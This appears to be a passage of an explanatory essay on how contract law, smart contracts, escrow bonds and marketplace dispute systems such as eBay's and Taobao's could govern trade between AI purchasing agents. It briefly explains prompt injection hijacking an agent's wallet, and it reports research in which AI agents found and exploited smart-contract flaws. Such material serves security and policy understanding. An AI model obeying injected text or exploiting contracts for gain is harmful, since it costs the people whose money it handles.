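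Now suppose the hinges are coming by sea. The contract requires delivery by the end of the month but doesn't mention port closures, and a strike closes the port for two weeks. English law excuses the seller only if the event makes performance impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed. A seller of Sudanese groundnuts tried to rely on this rule after the Suez Canal closed in 1956. In *Tsakiroglou v Noblee Thorl* (1961), the House of Lords held that the seller should have sent the nuts around the Cape of Good Hope, although that route was much longer and more expensive. By the same reasoning, the wholesaler would probably have to use another port at its own expense or compensate the buyer for late delivery.

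American law is somewhat more favorable to the seller. If the agreed unloading facilities fail through nobody's fault and a commercially reasonable alternative is available, the Uniform Commercial Code requires the seller to use it and the buyer to accept it. The code can also excuse a delay if timely delivery becomes impracticable because of an event that both sides assumed wouldn't happen.

Hadfield and Koh point out that instructions to an AI system have similar gaps. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield explored this comparison earlier in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot may knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases would walk around the vase, because law and custom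 supply the missing instruction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building AI systems that can predict how a human community would judge an action and use those predictions to fill such gaps.

The port closure exposes both kinds of gap. Contract law gives the two firms a rule to apply afterwards, but the furniture maker's agent has to decide what to do now. Its instructions were to get hinges for no more than £2 each by the end of the month, so it could spend £5,000 on air freight without breaking them. A human purchasing manager would probably ask first. The default rules can't help the furniture maker with this, because they divide losses between the two firms and don't specify what a firm would want its agent to do.

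### What the buyer gets if the hinges are bent

Default rules also cover remedies, so the agents needn't agree on a formula for damages in advance. If the hinges arrive bent, the furniture maker can normally reject them, recover its £7,400 and claim any extra cost of replacing them. If replacements cost £2.10 each, the extra cost is 25p per hinge, or £1,000 for all 4,000. The aim is to leave the buyer as well off as if the seller had performed the contract.

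Courts order a party to carry out a contract only when damages would be inadequate, and they may refuse even then. B2C2 asked for its bitcoin back, but the trial judge refused because the price had risen so much that returning the coins would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

Suppose the bent hinges also leave an assembly line idle, costing the furniture maker £20,000. Under the rule in *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), the wholesaler owes this sum only if both firms could reasonably have foreseen such a loss when they made the contract. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that default rules like this one encourage the better-informed side to share what it knows. The furniture maker's agent therefore has good reason to mention the assembly line, though the wholesaler might then charge more or take greater care.

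### Terms that an agent can find and check

The default rules for the port depend on which country's law governs the sale, and the agents may have accepted standard terms that override them. The agents may leave no reliable record of which law applies or which terms they accepted. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, and the blockchain company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026 to try to provide one.

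A seller that uses the protocol puts a small file at a fixed location on its website, where any agent can look for it. The file must contain a link to the seller's terms. The seller can also add stronger forms of proof, which the Legal Context Protocol's website divides into four levels:

- **Informational.** The agent finds the terms, and going ahead with the purchase counts as consent.
- **Provable.** The seller also publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the document that works like a fingerprint. Changing even one comma produces a different hash.
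- **Signed.** The buyer's agent adds a digital signature, which ties a particular party to a particular document.
- **Integrated.** The file links to other services, such as dispute resolution or escrow, in which a third party or program holds the payment until the conditions for its release are met.

Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, explains how the second level works in a sale. The seller's system sends a hash of the terms before payment. The buyer's agent downloads the terms, computes the hash itself and stops if the two don't match. If they do, it saves a copy of the terms and pays, and the receipt includes the same hash. Either side can later show that its saved copy is the version they used. Someone has to keep that copy, because nobody can reconstruct the terms from the hash.

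This would help a court determine which document the parties used, but not whether it bound them. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* acknowledges that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". A judge would still have to decide whether the terms were lawful and whether the hinges were bent.

The record could be particularly useful when parties dispute whether a term was part of their deal. In March 2017, Quoine had posted a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the statement wasn't part of the agreement, because Quoine hadn't given users sufficient notice of it. If each user's agent had downloaded the statement and signed its hash, Quoine would have had a much stronger argument. A court would still have to decide whether showing terms to a firm's software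 gives notice to the firm.

There is little evidence yet of how widely sellers use the protocol. Google, IBM and Wayfair are among its founding contributors, but neither the launch statement nor the research firm Four Pillars gives usage figures. Four Pillars sees several obstacles to adoption, including that sellers don't have to join and that the benefits come mainly in the rare case of a dispute. Another is that OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which are behind several of the main protocols for agents' purchases and payments, aren't founding contributors and could add the same functions to their own systems. Four Pillars discloses that it may have investments in projects it discusses, but these doubts are unlikely to promote them.

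### Is contract law ready?

Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) reports that Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, and Hoffman argue that the legal system isn't ready for trade between AI agents. According to the association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they expect courts to rely on doctrines that weren't designed for such agents, with costly and unpredictable results.

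McCormack gives an example in the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*. Over a weekend, a manufacturer's misconfigured purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions. The terms require the manufacturer to cover claims that outsiders bring against its suppliers, even if the suppliers are at fault. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. By the time anyone notices, the manufacturer has ratified (adopted) most of the deals by taking their benefits.

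The example shows how far a mistake can spread before a person sees it. Legally, the manufacturer is probably bound, and under section 14 it may have been bound before Monday. That result is harsh but not very hard to predict. The American Arbitration Association writes that contract law "has long accommodated automated contracting". The law firm FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* takes the middle position that courts can hold a principal to a deal without deciding whether a machine has intentions, but that it is harder to say when the principal agreed if no person browsed, clicked or reviewed anything.

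Existing law works well for a routine sale when both firms admit to using the agents. McCormack and Hoffman's argument is stronger where the outcome depends on what somebody knew, as with the 18.5p hinges. Firms could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing that either side may cancel an order priced more than, say, 30% away from a published benchmark. In the Quoine case, Mance considered the argument that traders should protect themselves with such terms. He replied that parties could also have written terms for many of the situations in which judges developed rules on mistake, misrepresentation and duress, and that courts had still given relief when they hadn't.

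## Smart contracts as a substitute for courts

A buyer who receives bent hinges has to find the seller, sue and collect, even when the law is clearly on the buyer's side. For a £7,400 order from abroad, the legal fees may exceed the value of the order. A program that holds the payment until the goods arrive might spare the buyer this trouble. Some enthusiasts think such programs, known as smart contracts, could replace much of contract law.

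### From vending machines to blockchains

Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, modeled the idea on the vending machine. A customer puts in coins and gets a drink at the displayed price, without knowing who owns the machine. The owner doesn't need to trust the customer either, as long as breaking into the machine costs more than the coins inside are worth. *Smart Contracts* proposes doing the same with any valuable property that people control digitally. One example is a car with a digital lock. If someone buys the car on credit, the lender keeps a back door into the lock in case the payments stop, and the final payment permanently disables the back door.

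On a blockchain, many computers run the same program and check one another's results, so no single company can quietly change the outcome the way a vending machine's owner could rig the machine. Raskin (2017) argues in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* that such shared ledgers make it easier to enforce contracts without turning to the state.

The argument for replacing courts with smart contracts is strongest for a swap of two digital tokens. A program can ensure that both transfers happen in a single step or that neither happens. This removes the prisoner's dilemma, because neither side can take the other's token and keep its own. The swap therefore doesn't require traders who care about future deals and can't easily change their names, as honest trade does in Milgrom and colleagues' model.

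AI agents are well placed to use smart contracts. An agent can read the code and test it with pretend money before it pays, and it doesn't have to guess how a judge in another country would interpret the terms. It can do this even for a 20p purchase, which nobody would take to court.

### An escrow program, state by state

A blockchain can't hold physical goods such as hinges, so the program can't swap them for money, but it can hold the payment in escrow. The furniture maker's agent might pay for the hinges with a stablecoin, a token designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency. An escrow program is always in one of a few states, and only certain events can move it to another.

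| State | Event | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | The buyer's agent deposits £7,400 | Holds the money and moves to *funded* |
| **Funded** | An agreed source reports delivery before the deadline | Starts a seven-day inspection period and moves to *delivered* |
| **Funded** | The deadline passes with no report | Refunds the buyer and closes |
| **Delivered** | The buyer's agent confirms that the hinges are sound | Pays the seller and closes |
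| **Delivered** | Seven days pass in silence | Pays the seller and closes |
| **Delivered** | The buyer's agent objects | Freezes the money and moves to *disputed* |

Once the buyer has paid in, neither side can take the money out alone. The timeouts determine who loses if one side stays silent. Without the seven-day limit, the furniture maker could keep the hinges and never confirm, but the limit also means that a furniture maker whose agent is offline for a week pays for bent hinges. The law's default rules involve similar choices, but a judge can sometimes excuse a late complaint.

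The table gives no way out of the disputed state. If the program keeps the money until both agents agree how to split it, a furniture maker that has received good hinges can still object and offer to settle for a 30% discount. The wholesaler would be better off accepting £5,180 than getting nothing. Similarly, a wholesaler that shipped rejects could refuse to agree to a refund unless it kept some of the money. To prevent this, the program needs an outside report on whether the hinges were sound.

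### How large a bond the seller needs

An oracle is a source that supplies a smart contract with facts from outside the blockchain. It could be a courier's tracking system, a sensor or a human inspector. Oracles sometimes miss bad deliveries, so a refund alone may not deter cheating. The contract can also require the seller to post a bond, which the seller forfeits if the oracle reports cheating.

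Suppose a seller gains *g* by cheating, after allowing for any refunds, and the oracle detects cheating with probability *q*. If the bond is *B*, a cheat loses *qB* on average, so honesty pays when

*qB* ≥ *g*.

If a seller could gain £40 on a £100 order by shipping rejects, and an oracle detects 80% of cheating, the seller's bond must be at least £40/0.8, or £50, to deter cheating. With a £45 bond, a seller who cheated would gain £40 and lose only £36 on average. If the oracle detected only 20% of cheating, the bond would have to be at least £200, twice the price of the goods.

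The seller can't use this money for anything else while the order is open. If its capital could otherwise earn 10% a year, tying up £50 for 30 days costs about 41p, which is 8% of the profit for a seller that makes £5 on each order. With the weaker oracle and the £200 bond, the cost rises to £1.64, a third of the profit. The buyer's £100 is also tied up, which costs the buyer 82p at the same rate. These costs are close to zero for a digital service that takes a minute to deliver.

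Wrongly condemning an honest seller can be more expensive than missing a dishonest one. If the oracle does so with probability *e*, honest sellers sometimes lose their bonds too, and the condition becomes *B* ≥ *g*/(*q* − *e*). With *e* at 5%, the required bond rises only to about £53, but an honest seller now loses £2.67 per order on average, more than half its profit. If the oracle condemned honest and dishonest sellers equally often, no bond would deter cheating.

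Courts tie up much less capital than bonds. A buyer who wins in court can usually pursue anything the seller owns, so one warehouse backs every order at once. A seller with 1,000 open orders of £100 would need £50,000 in bonds, at a cost of £5,000 a year. A single £5,000 bond shared among the orders wouldn't deter cheating, because the seller would gain £40,000 by cheating on all of them. But a bond is available when the buyer needs it, while a warehouse may be abroad or already mortgaged.

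### What an oracle can report

A courier can report that a box of the right weight has arrived, but not whether the hinges inside are straight. An inspector could open the box and check, which might be worth paying £60 for on the furniture maker's order, but not on a £20 order.

A machine that hands over the goods itself avoids part of this difficulty. In *Blockchain Vending Machine*, Schär, Schuler and Wagner propose a vending machine controlled by a smart contract, through which anyone could buy or sell physical goods. The contract would release the goods itself, so it wouldn't need a courier to report that the buyer had access to them. But it would still need a way to tell whether a seller had put in a working phone or a broken one.

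Using several oracles helps if they make different mistakes. If three independent inspectors are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and the £50 bond can fall to about £45. If all three are copies of the same AI model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the extra two are a waste of money.

An oracle also gives people something new to attack. If one report decides who gets £7,400, the side that stands to lose might pay thousands of pounds to change it. Sometimes people can change the fact being reported, such as the market price of a little-traded token, without bribing the oracle.

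### When the port closes

Suppose again that a strike closes the port and the hinge contract doesn't mention strikes. A court could apply the default rules, but the escrow program refunds the furniture maker at the deadline, even if the ship is waiting just outside the port.

The agents could include a rule allowing them to extend the deadline if both sign. But if the market price has fallen from £1.85 to £1.50 per hinge, the furniture maker saves £1,400 by refusing to sign, taking the refund and buying elsewhere. Szabo saw the need for exceptions from the beginning, noting that a program enforcing a car loan shouldn't disable the car while it is doing 75 miles an hour on a motorway.

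AI agents could write many more exceptions into a smart contract than human lawyers have time for, but each one adds code and therefore more chances for error. The alternative is to let a person pause or change the contract when something unexpected happens. This is often sensible, but the traders then have to trust that person, and the contract was supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

### The DAO

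A smart contract carries out what its programmers wrote, whether or not they meant it. The best-known example is the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In the spring of 2016, investors put in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $150 million. They could vote on what to fund, or leave with their share. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any English description of it.

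When a member left the DAO, its code sent out the member's ether before reducing their recorded balance. On 17 June an attacker used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another. Because the balance hadn't changed yet, the DAO kept paying. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the withdrawals were legitimate because the code allowed them.

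The DAO's rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, during which Ethereum's users argued over whether to take it back. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% of the votes were in favour, although the voters held only around 5% of all ether. On 20 July most of the network adopted a new version of Ethereum that moved the money to a program from which investors could withdraw it. Critics said this rewrote Ethereum's history, though the old transactions stayed on the ledger and the new software overrode their result. A minority refused to switch, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic.

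The users had acted much like a court that sets aside an unfair bargain, but without a judge or any established rules on when to intervene. The DAO held about one seventh of all ether, so its failure threatened all the network's users, but a furniture maker that loses £7,400 to a coding error can't expect a network to change its software.

Such rescues still happen. Gnosis Chain, another blockchain, changed its software to recover $9 million lost in a hack of the trading platform Balancer (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*). When a hacker created about $570 million of new tokens in a 2022 attack on the crypto exchange Binance, the company stepped in and limited the loss to around $115 million (Matthews, 2026, *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). So "code is law", the slogan that whatever a program permits is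 allowed, poorly describes how blockchains work when enough money is at stake.

### Was it fraud to exploit Mango Markets?

In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. He pushed up the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, by trading with himself and buying more of it on other exchanges, where Mango's oracle looked up the price. The oracle accurately reported the inflated price. Eisenberg then used contracts tied to that price as collateral to borrow other users' cryptocurrency, which prosecutors say he never meant to repay.

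Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy. Mango's token holders voted for a settlement in which he returned about $67 million and kept the rest. The settlement didn't bind prosecutors, and in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud.

In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three of Eisenberg's convictions. He vacated the two commodities counts because the government had brought them in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no evidence of a lie. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at trial showed that users had to promise to repay. The button Eisenberg pressed was labelled "borrow", but the judge thought it could just as well have said "access collateral". Mango had also itself measured the collateral's value, so Eisenberg hadn't misstated it.

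According to DL News, prosecutors argued in their appeal brief of 22 December 2025 that "borrow" ordinarily implies repaying, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also compared Mango's code to the software that banks use to approve loans, which nobody thinks people can legally deceive. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet, so the 2025 acquittal still stands.

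This is a narrow victory for "code is law". Eisenberg won partly because Mango had published so few rules in ordinary language. A platform could weaken the same defence with one sentence saying that borrowers must repay. The law firm WilmerHale points out another limit in *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). The judge accepted that a platform's features can shape what its users may expect of one another, but didn't think those features excused conduct on other exchanges.

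The Singapore judges in the Quoine case also let the ether trades stand, but by applying contract law. In both cases, the party that relied on the code won, but it needed a court ruling to do so.

### Stolen keys and flawed code

Nobody knows exactly how much money people lose through smart contracts, partly because the usual figures cover all kinds of crypto theft. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) reports two estimates for July to September: $1.28 billion in 268 incidents and $1.18 billion in 107. The totals are fairly close, but the two tallies use different definitions of an incident. Neither includes the amount of honest trade that the same technology supported, so we can't use them to tell whether smart contracts are riskier than ordinary payments.

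The largest loss of the year came shortly afterwards. On 30 October Binance said that suspected hackers had taken around $6.3 billion, about five times either estimate for the whole third quarter. According to Matthews, the company's first investigations suggested that hackers had got in through a software engineer's laptop and were eventually able to approve withdrawals. The reported cause was therefore not a flaw in a smart contract. Even flawless code can't protect money from a thief who can give it valid instructions, and an AI agent that controls a private key creates the same danger.

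AI is also making flaws in the code easier to find. In late 2025, researchers working with Anthropic tested AI agents on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. In simulation, the agents produced attacks worth $4.6 million in total on the contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. The researchers then gave two models 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. The search by one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract.

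That was barely profitable, but much stronger models have appeared since. When a search costs around a dollar, even a contract that holds a few hundred pounds is worth examining. A flaw in a popular escrow program would endanger every order that uses it.

Developers can run the same search before they launch a contract. OpenAI urges them to use AI for defence in *Introducing EVMbench*, which presents a test of how well agents find, repair and exploit flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that the agents' main difficulty in that test was finding the flaws, rather than fixing or exploiting them. This is fairly good news for careful developers, since they can search for as long as they like before any money is at risk.

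Smart contracts are harder to repair after launch. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 541 real attacks. It checks whether an agent's repair stops the original attack without blocking legitimate transactions by replaying both against the new code. This check is possible only for contracts that someone can upgrade. Making a contract unchangeable prevents anyone from cheating its users by altering it, but also prevents anyone from fixing it.

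### A legal system proposed by an AI agent

On 7 February 2026 an AI agent posted a plan for an "Agent Escrow Protocol" on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had opened the month before. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the post, which begins with an agent that pays another agent for a service and never receives it. The post presents the plan as the first complete legal system for autonomous AI agents. Each of the plan's three parts does a job that the law already does for people.

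| Part of the plan | What it does | Legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **Escrow contract** | Holds the payment and moves it through a series of states | Remedies for breach of contract |
| **Arbitrator network** | Lets neutral third parties, who have put up collateral, divide the money in a dispute | Courts and arbitration |
| **Policy engine** | Enforces limits on what an agent may spend | Limits on an agent's authority |

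Dividing the money improves on the simple program above, which can only pay or refund the whole sum. If 400 of the 4,000 hinges are bent, an arbitrator could return £740 to the furniture maker and send the rest to the wholesaler.

The arbitrators' collateral addresses the problem of corrupt judges, which Milgrom and colleagues left partly unsolved. The bond formula applies here too. A wholesaler that stands to lose £7,400 might offer an arbitrator almost that much for a favourable ruling. If corrupt rulings are detected half the time, the arbitrator must have at least £14,800 at stake. Someone must also decide whether a ruling was corrupt, and that person may be open to bribes too. Some blockchain projects give such decisions to crowd juries, but the jurors also need a reason to be honest.

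In a prompt injection attack, text hidden in a message or web page hijacks an agent. The spending limits are meant to stop such an attack from emptying the agent's wallet. A limit of £500 a day caps the daily loss at £500, but it allows hijacked purchases as well as genuine ones up to that amount, so the principal may still want to recover the money from someone.

The plan is not good evidence that AI agents have independently discovered the need for law. Dube and colleagues examined the software that most Moltbook agents run on and found that their posts depend mainly on the text the model is given when it writes, including a file describing the agent's identity and its instructions. The agent also posted in a community named after USDC, a dollar stablecoin, where a payment scheme was a natural topic. Language models also learn from human writing, which contains plenty about escrow and arbitration.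 The plan is more interesting as a design, because it starts with code that holds money and soon needs judges and limits on authority.

### Where code is enough

How far a program can replace a court depends mostly on whether it can check for itself that both sides have performed.

| Transaction | Who or what checks performance | What may still need a court |
|---|---|---|
| **Swapping two tokens** | The program | A claim that one of the tokens was stolen |
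| **Buying the factors of a large number** | The program, by multiplying them | Very little |
| **Renting an hour of computing** | The cloud company's records | A claim that the records are wrong |
| **Buying 4,000 hinges** | A courier and perhaps an inspector | Hidden defects, port closures and losses larger than the bond |
| **Designing a shop's interior** | A person's judgment | Most serious disputes |

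Even when a smart contract executes a swap perfectly, it cannot settle the rights of third parties. It will transfer a stolen token, but the previous owner can still sue, and the contract cannot check whether the buyer had notice of the theft.

A program also can't pay out more than it holds. An escrow account holding the £7,400 price and a £5,000 bond won't cover the £20,000 that an idle assembly line might cost the furniture maker. The wholesaler could post a larger bond, but it would need one on every order to guard against a rare loss. For orders like this, it makes more sense to let the program handle the payment and leave large or unusual losses to a court or arbitrator.

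Small purchases are different because the buyer can't realistically go to court. If two strangers' agents traded across a border for sums as small as those in Project Deal, a buyer who received a broken lamp wouldn't hire a lawyer. An escrow program with a modest bond and an oracle that is right four times out of five would make some bad decisions, but it would still serve the buyer better than a legal right that costs too much to enforce.

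## How automated marketplaces set rules and settle disputes

Large online marketplaces already settle disputes over purchases too small to justify going to court. Each marketplace is in effect a private legal system in which one company admits the traders, writes the rules, holds the money and decides the disputes. Their record is a useful guide to how rules can support trade between AI agents.

### Rules that one company writes and enforces

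eBay controls who may trade on its site. Since 20 February 2026 it has barred "buy-for-me agents" and other software that places orders without human review, unless the software has eBay's permission, according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*. The furniture maker's agent would need that permission before it could buy a single hinge there.

eBay also regulates what sellers may list and decides which listings to promote. That choice can cause huge swings in a seller's income, according to Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, an account by the man who ran eBay's dispute resolution from 2003 to 2011. Placement seems to affect AI shoppers too. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a test in which agents built on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the display 77% of the time.

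After a sale on eBay, buyers and sellers rate each other. The ratings serve much the same purpose as the list of unpaid judgments that Milgrom and colleagues describe, but nobody checks the facts first, so the ratings themselves cause disputes. Over eight years, an outside company, SquareTrade, mediated several million of these disputes.

If a buyer complains, eBay can hold the seller's money until it has settled the matter. eBay's *User Agreement* also lets it demote a seller's listings or close the account "in our sole discretion". A court that rules for a victim still has to find the defendant's money, whereas a marketplace often already has it.

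### A claim for a lamp that never arrived

Suppose a shopper pays an overseas seller $20 for a lamp, and the delivery date passes without a parcel. eBay's *Get help with an item that hasn't arrived* and eBay's *Help a buyer with an item they didn’t receive* describe what happens next from each side:

1. **Filing.** The buyer has 30 days from the estimated delivery date to report the problem and ask for either a refund or the lamp. eBay may put the payment on hold.
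2. **The seller's answer.** The seller has three business days to refund the buyer, offer a replacement or provide tracking details that show delivery. For expensive orders, above $750 on the American site, the details should include a signature.
3. **eBay's decision.** If the two can't agree, the buyer can ask eBay to step in. eBay normally answers within 48 hours, and a buyer who wins should get the refund within another 48.
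4. **Appeal.** The loser has 30 days to appeal with new information, such as proof that the parcel went to the wrong address. eBay hears the appeal itself and gives a final decision, usually within 48 hours, according to eBay's *Appeal the outcome of a case as a seller*.

If nobody delays, the buyer gets the money back in about a week. This is possible because eBay mostly checks whether a carrier recorded a delivery, which software can do, rather than whether the lamp arrived. If the buyer complains and tracking then shows that the parcel has reached the buyer's postcode, the claim closes automatically within 24 hours unless the buyer asks eBay to step in. Like an escrow program that uses the carrier as its oracle, this process can fail when the carrier's record is wrong, such as when a courier records a delivery after leaving the lamp at the wrong house on the right street.

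### Thirty dollars to recover twenty

A victim who cares only about the money will file a claim only if the expected award is larger than the cost of claiming. If the award is *J*, the chance of winning is *p* and the claim costs *C*, then *pJ* must be greater than *C*. (Milgrom and colleagues' condition on appeals is the same, with a judge who never errs.) Here is what the buyer of the $20 lamp gains or loses on average by claiming:

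| | Procedure costs $30 | Procedure costs 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is certain to win** | Loses $10 | Gains $19.50 |
| **Buyer has an even chance** | Loses $20 | Gains $9.50 |
| **Chance of winning that makes a claim worthwhile** | None is high enough | Anything above 2.5% |

With the $30 procedure, a seller can take the money, ship nothing and expect no claim, however clearly the rules favour the buyer. Making the loser repay the fee helps only buyers with more than a 60% chance of winning, because a buyer would then risk $30 to gain $20.

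The 50-cent procedure gives the rules some effect, but refunds alone may not deter cheating. If 80% of victims claim and 90% of those win, the seller refunds 72% of the stolen payments and keeps an average of $5.60 per lamp, more than the $5 it might have earned honestly. The marketplace therefore also needs bad ratings or expulsion to make cheating less profitable than honest selling.

Claims that cost little to file also help dishonest buyers. A buyer who received the lamp gains on average by claiming it never arrived if the lie has more than a 2.5% chance of success, and an AI agent could file thousands of such claims. eBay's tracking rule blocks the simplest version of this fraud, and eBay can suspend buyers who abuse its guarantee or stop covering them.

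Someone still has to pay for the procedure. Rule's team considered charging a filing fee, but he thought it would be hard to persuade anyone to pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute. eBay instead paid for it as a cost of keeping its customers.

### What eBay learned from its own disputes

Only about 1% of eBay purchases led to disputes, but that came to more than 60 million a year. US federal district courts received 294,336 civil cases in the year to March 2011, about one for every 200 eBay disputes. A staff of 1,000 mediators would each have had to settle about 240 eBay disputes every working day.

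Rule's team therefore wrote software that identified the problem and helped the two sides negotiate, and eBay decided only the cases they couldn't settle. eBay also gave buyers a strike for each item they didn't pay for, and expelled those with too many. Buyers could appeal, and eBay used a cruder method to reduce its staff's work on these cases. It automatically granted every first appeal, without telling buyers about this policy. Because 98% of appeals were first appeals, staff had to read only a few thousand a year.

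To find out whether all this paid for itself, *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (Rule, 2013) compared buyers who filed a dispute in a particular month with buyers who didn't. For each of the hundreds of thousands of accounts in the sample, the study divided the buyer's spending in the three months after that month by their spending in the three months before.

| Buyers | Later spending as a share of earlier spending |
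|---|---|
| **Filed no dispute** | About 108% |
| **Filed a dispute** | About 114% |
| **Won outright** | About 114% |
| **Settled with the seller** | About 117% |
| **Lost** | Less than the winners, but more than 108% |
| **Waited more than six weeks for a result** | Less than 108% |

Rule concluded that a fast, fair procedure makes buyers trust the marketplace, even if they lose. The results fit that explanation, but he didn't assign disputes to buyers at random, and buyers who file disputes may differ from the rest. Someone who has begun to buy more often is more likely to run into a problem, and might have kept buying more anyway. The group that filed no dispute also includes people who had a bad purchase and left without complaining, which lowers its average. By the time Rule published the figures, he ran a company that sold dispute resolution software. The finding about slow cases is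 perhaps the most useful for designers, although those cases were under 1% of the accounts.

### When the operator is also the judge

Rule arrived at eBay thinking the company could be a credible mediator because it was neither buyer nor seller. He soon found that eBay "is rarely seen as an impartial figure". It charges fees, promotes some listings over others and suspends accounts, so it has its own interests in most disputes.

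A marketplace's ordinary income can give it an incentive to favour one side in a dispute, similar to that of the bribe-taking judges Milgrom and colleagues worried about. Suppose a seller pays the marketplace $5,000 a year in fees, while a buyer's purchases bring in $10. If ruling against the seller raises the chance that the seller leaves by even one percentage point, the marketplace loses an average of $50 in annual fees, more than it earns from the buyer. If sellers have nowhere else to go, the marketplace may instead favour buyers.

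The losing side in a dispute may have little recourse, as a 2026 case shows. Miss C sold an item on eBay's British site, and the buyer claimed under the money-back guarantee. eBay told her she had a strong case, then ruled for the buyer, who got a refund and kept the item. She was told she could appeal, and later that she couldn't. In decision *DRN-6195491*, the Financial Ombudsman Service agreed that she had ended up with neither the item nor the money. It didn't uphold her complaint because it could examine only eBay's regulated payment company, and the unregulated marketplace had made the decision.

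Buyers who pay by card can also request a chargeback, in which the bank that issued the card decides whether to reverse the payment. According to eBay, filing a chargeback immediately closes any claim under its guarantee for the same purchase, so a buyer can't pursue both. The seller has five calendar days to accept or contest the chargeback, according to eDesk, a company that sells customer service software.

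The card issuer deciding a chargeback has no stake in eBay's fees, but the buyer is its customer. Chargebacks show that the cost of a procedure matters to the accused as much as to the victim. If contesting one takes $15 of staff time, a seller should fight over a $20 lamp only if the chance of winning is above 75%. A patent application, *System and method for unified dispute resolution*, describes software that lets merchants automatically accept every chargeback below a chosen amount. This is sensible for each merchant, but it guarantees that false claims below that amount succeed. Chargebacks also did nothing for eBay's business, since the rise in later spending in Rule's data disappeared among buyers who had gone to their card issuer.

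### Juries of shoppers at Taobao

Taobao, the Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, asked users to settle disputes as volunteer jurors. The juries first heard cases from merchants who thought Taobao had punished them unfairly, and in June 2013 they began hearing shoppers' complaints too, according to *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, an article on Alibaba's news site, Alizila.

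Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, examined all 618,329 purchase disputes that Taobao's juries decided between June 2016 and February 2018. Jurors voted independently and saw the evidence but not the parties' names. The first side to reach a set number of votes won. The median case took 73 minutes when the threshold was 7 votes and 22 hours when it was 16. Taobao's staff usually took three or four days.

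Sellers complained that the juries were biased against them, since 80% of the jurors were buyers. Kwan and colleagues tested this by comparing jurors who voted on the same case. Sellers were about 4 percentage points more likely than buyers to side with the seller. Because about 40% of all votes went to sellers, this means jurors who were sellers were roughly 10% more likely to vote for the seller. The gap was as wide as 23 points among complete beginners but shrank by 95% among jurors with a typical amount of experience. In simulations, the bias changed the result in at most 2% of cases, and raising the threshold from 7 votes to 16 barely helped, because the extra jurors had less experience.

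The study can't show how often the juries were right, because nobody knows the correct answer to each dispute, but it does suggest that jurors read the evidence. Taobao's jurors cast about ten votes per case. If they had voted at random with the same overall lean towards buyers, the seller's share of the vote would have had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across cases. The actual figure was 33, so jurors agreed with one another far more often than they would have by chance.

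Fewer than 100 of these decisions are marked as appealed. The losers may have thought the verdicts were fair, or that a $20 purchase wasn't worth more of their time.

Juries only partly remove the operator's conflict of interest. When a seller refused a refund, the buyer alone chose between a jury and Taobao's staff. Taobao also enforces the verdicts. According to Sixth Tone, it can freeze the payment, take money from a seller's deposit, lower a user's rating or exclude the loser from the site.

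### Paying jurors to agree

Taobao gave its jurors experience points however they voted. Strangers judging disputes on a blockchain may need a stronger reason to be careful. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) points out that a juror who earns a flat fee and doesn't care who wins does best by flipping a coin.

Kleros, a dispute service on the Ethereum blockchain, tries to get jurors to vote truthfully by making them stake tokens on their votes. It draws a jury at random and pays those who vote with the majority, while those in the minority lose part of their stake. The design relies on a Schelling point, the option people pick when they want to match one another but can't talk. For example, if people are asked to choose the same square from a board on which only one is black, most choose the black one. Kleros's jurors are supposed to vote for the truth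 because they expect the other jurors to do the same.

Suppose three jurors must decide whether a buyer's lamp arrived. Each juror earns $5 for voting with the majority and loses $10 for voting against it. The seller has provided a tracking number, but a careful juror notices that it belongs to someone else's parcel, so the buyer should win. The vote that pays this juror more depends on how likely each of the other two is to notice the same thing.

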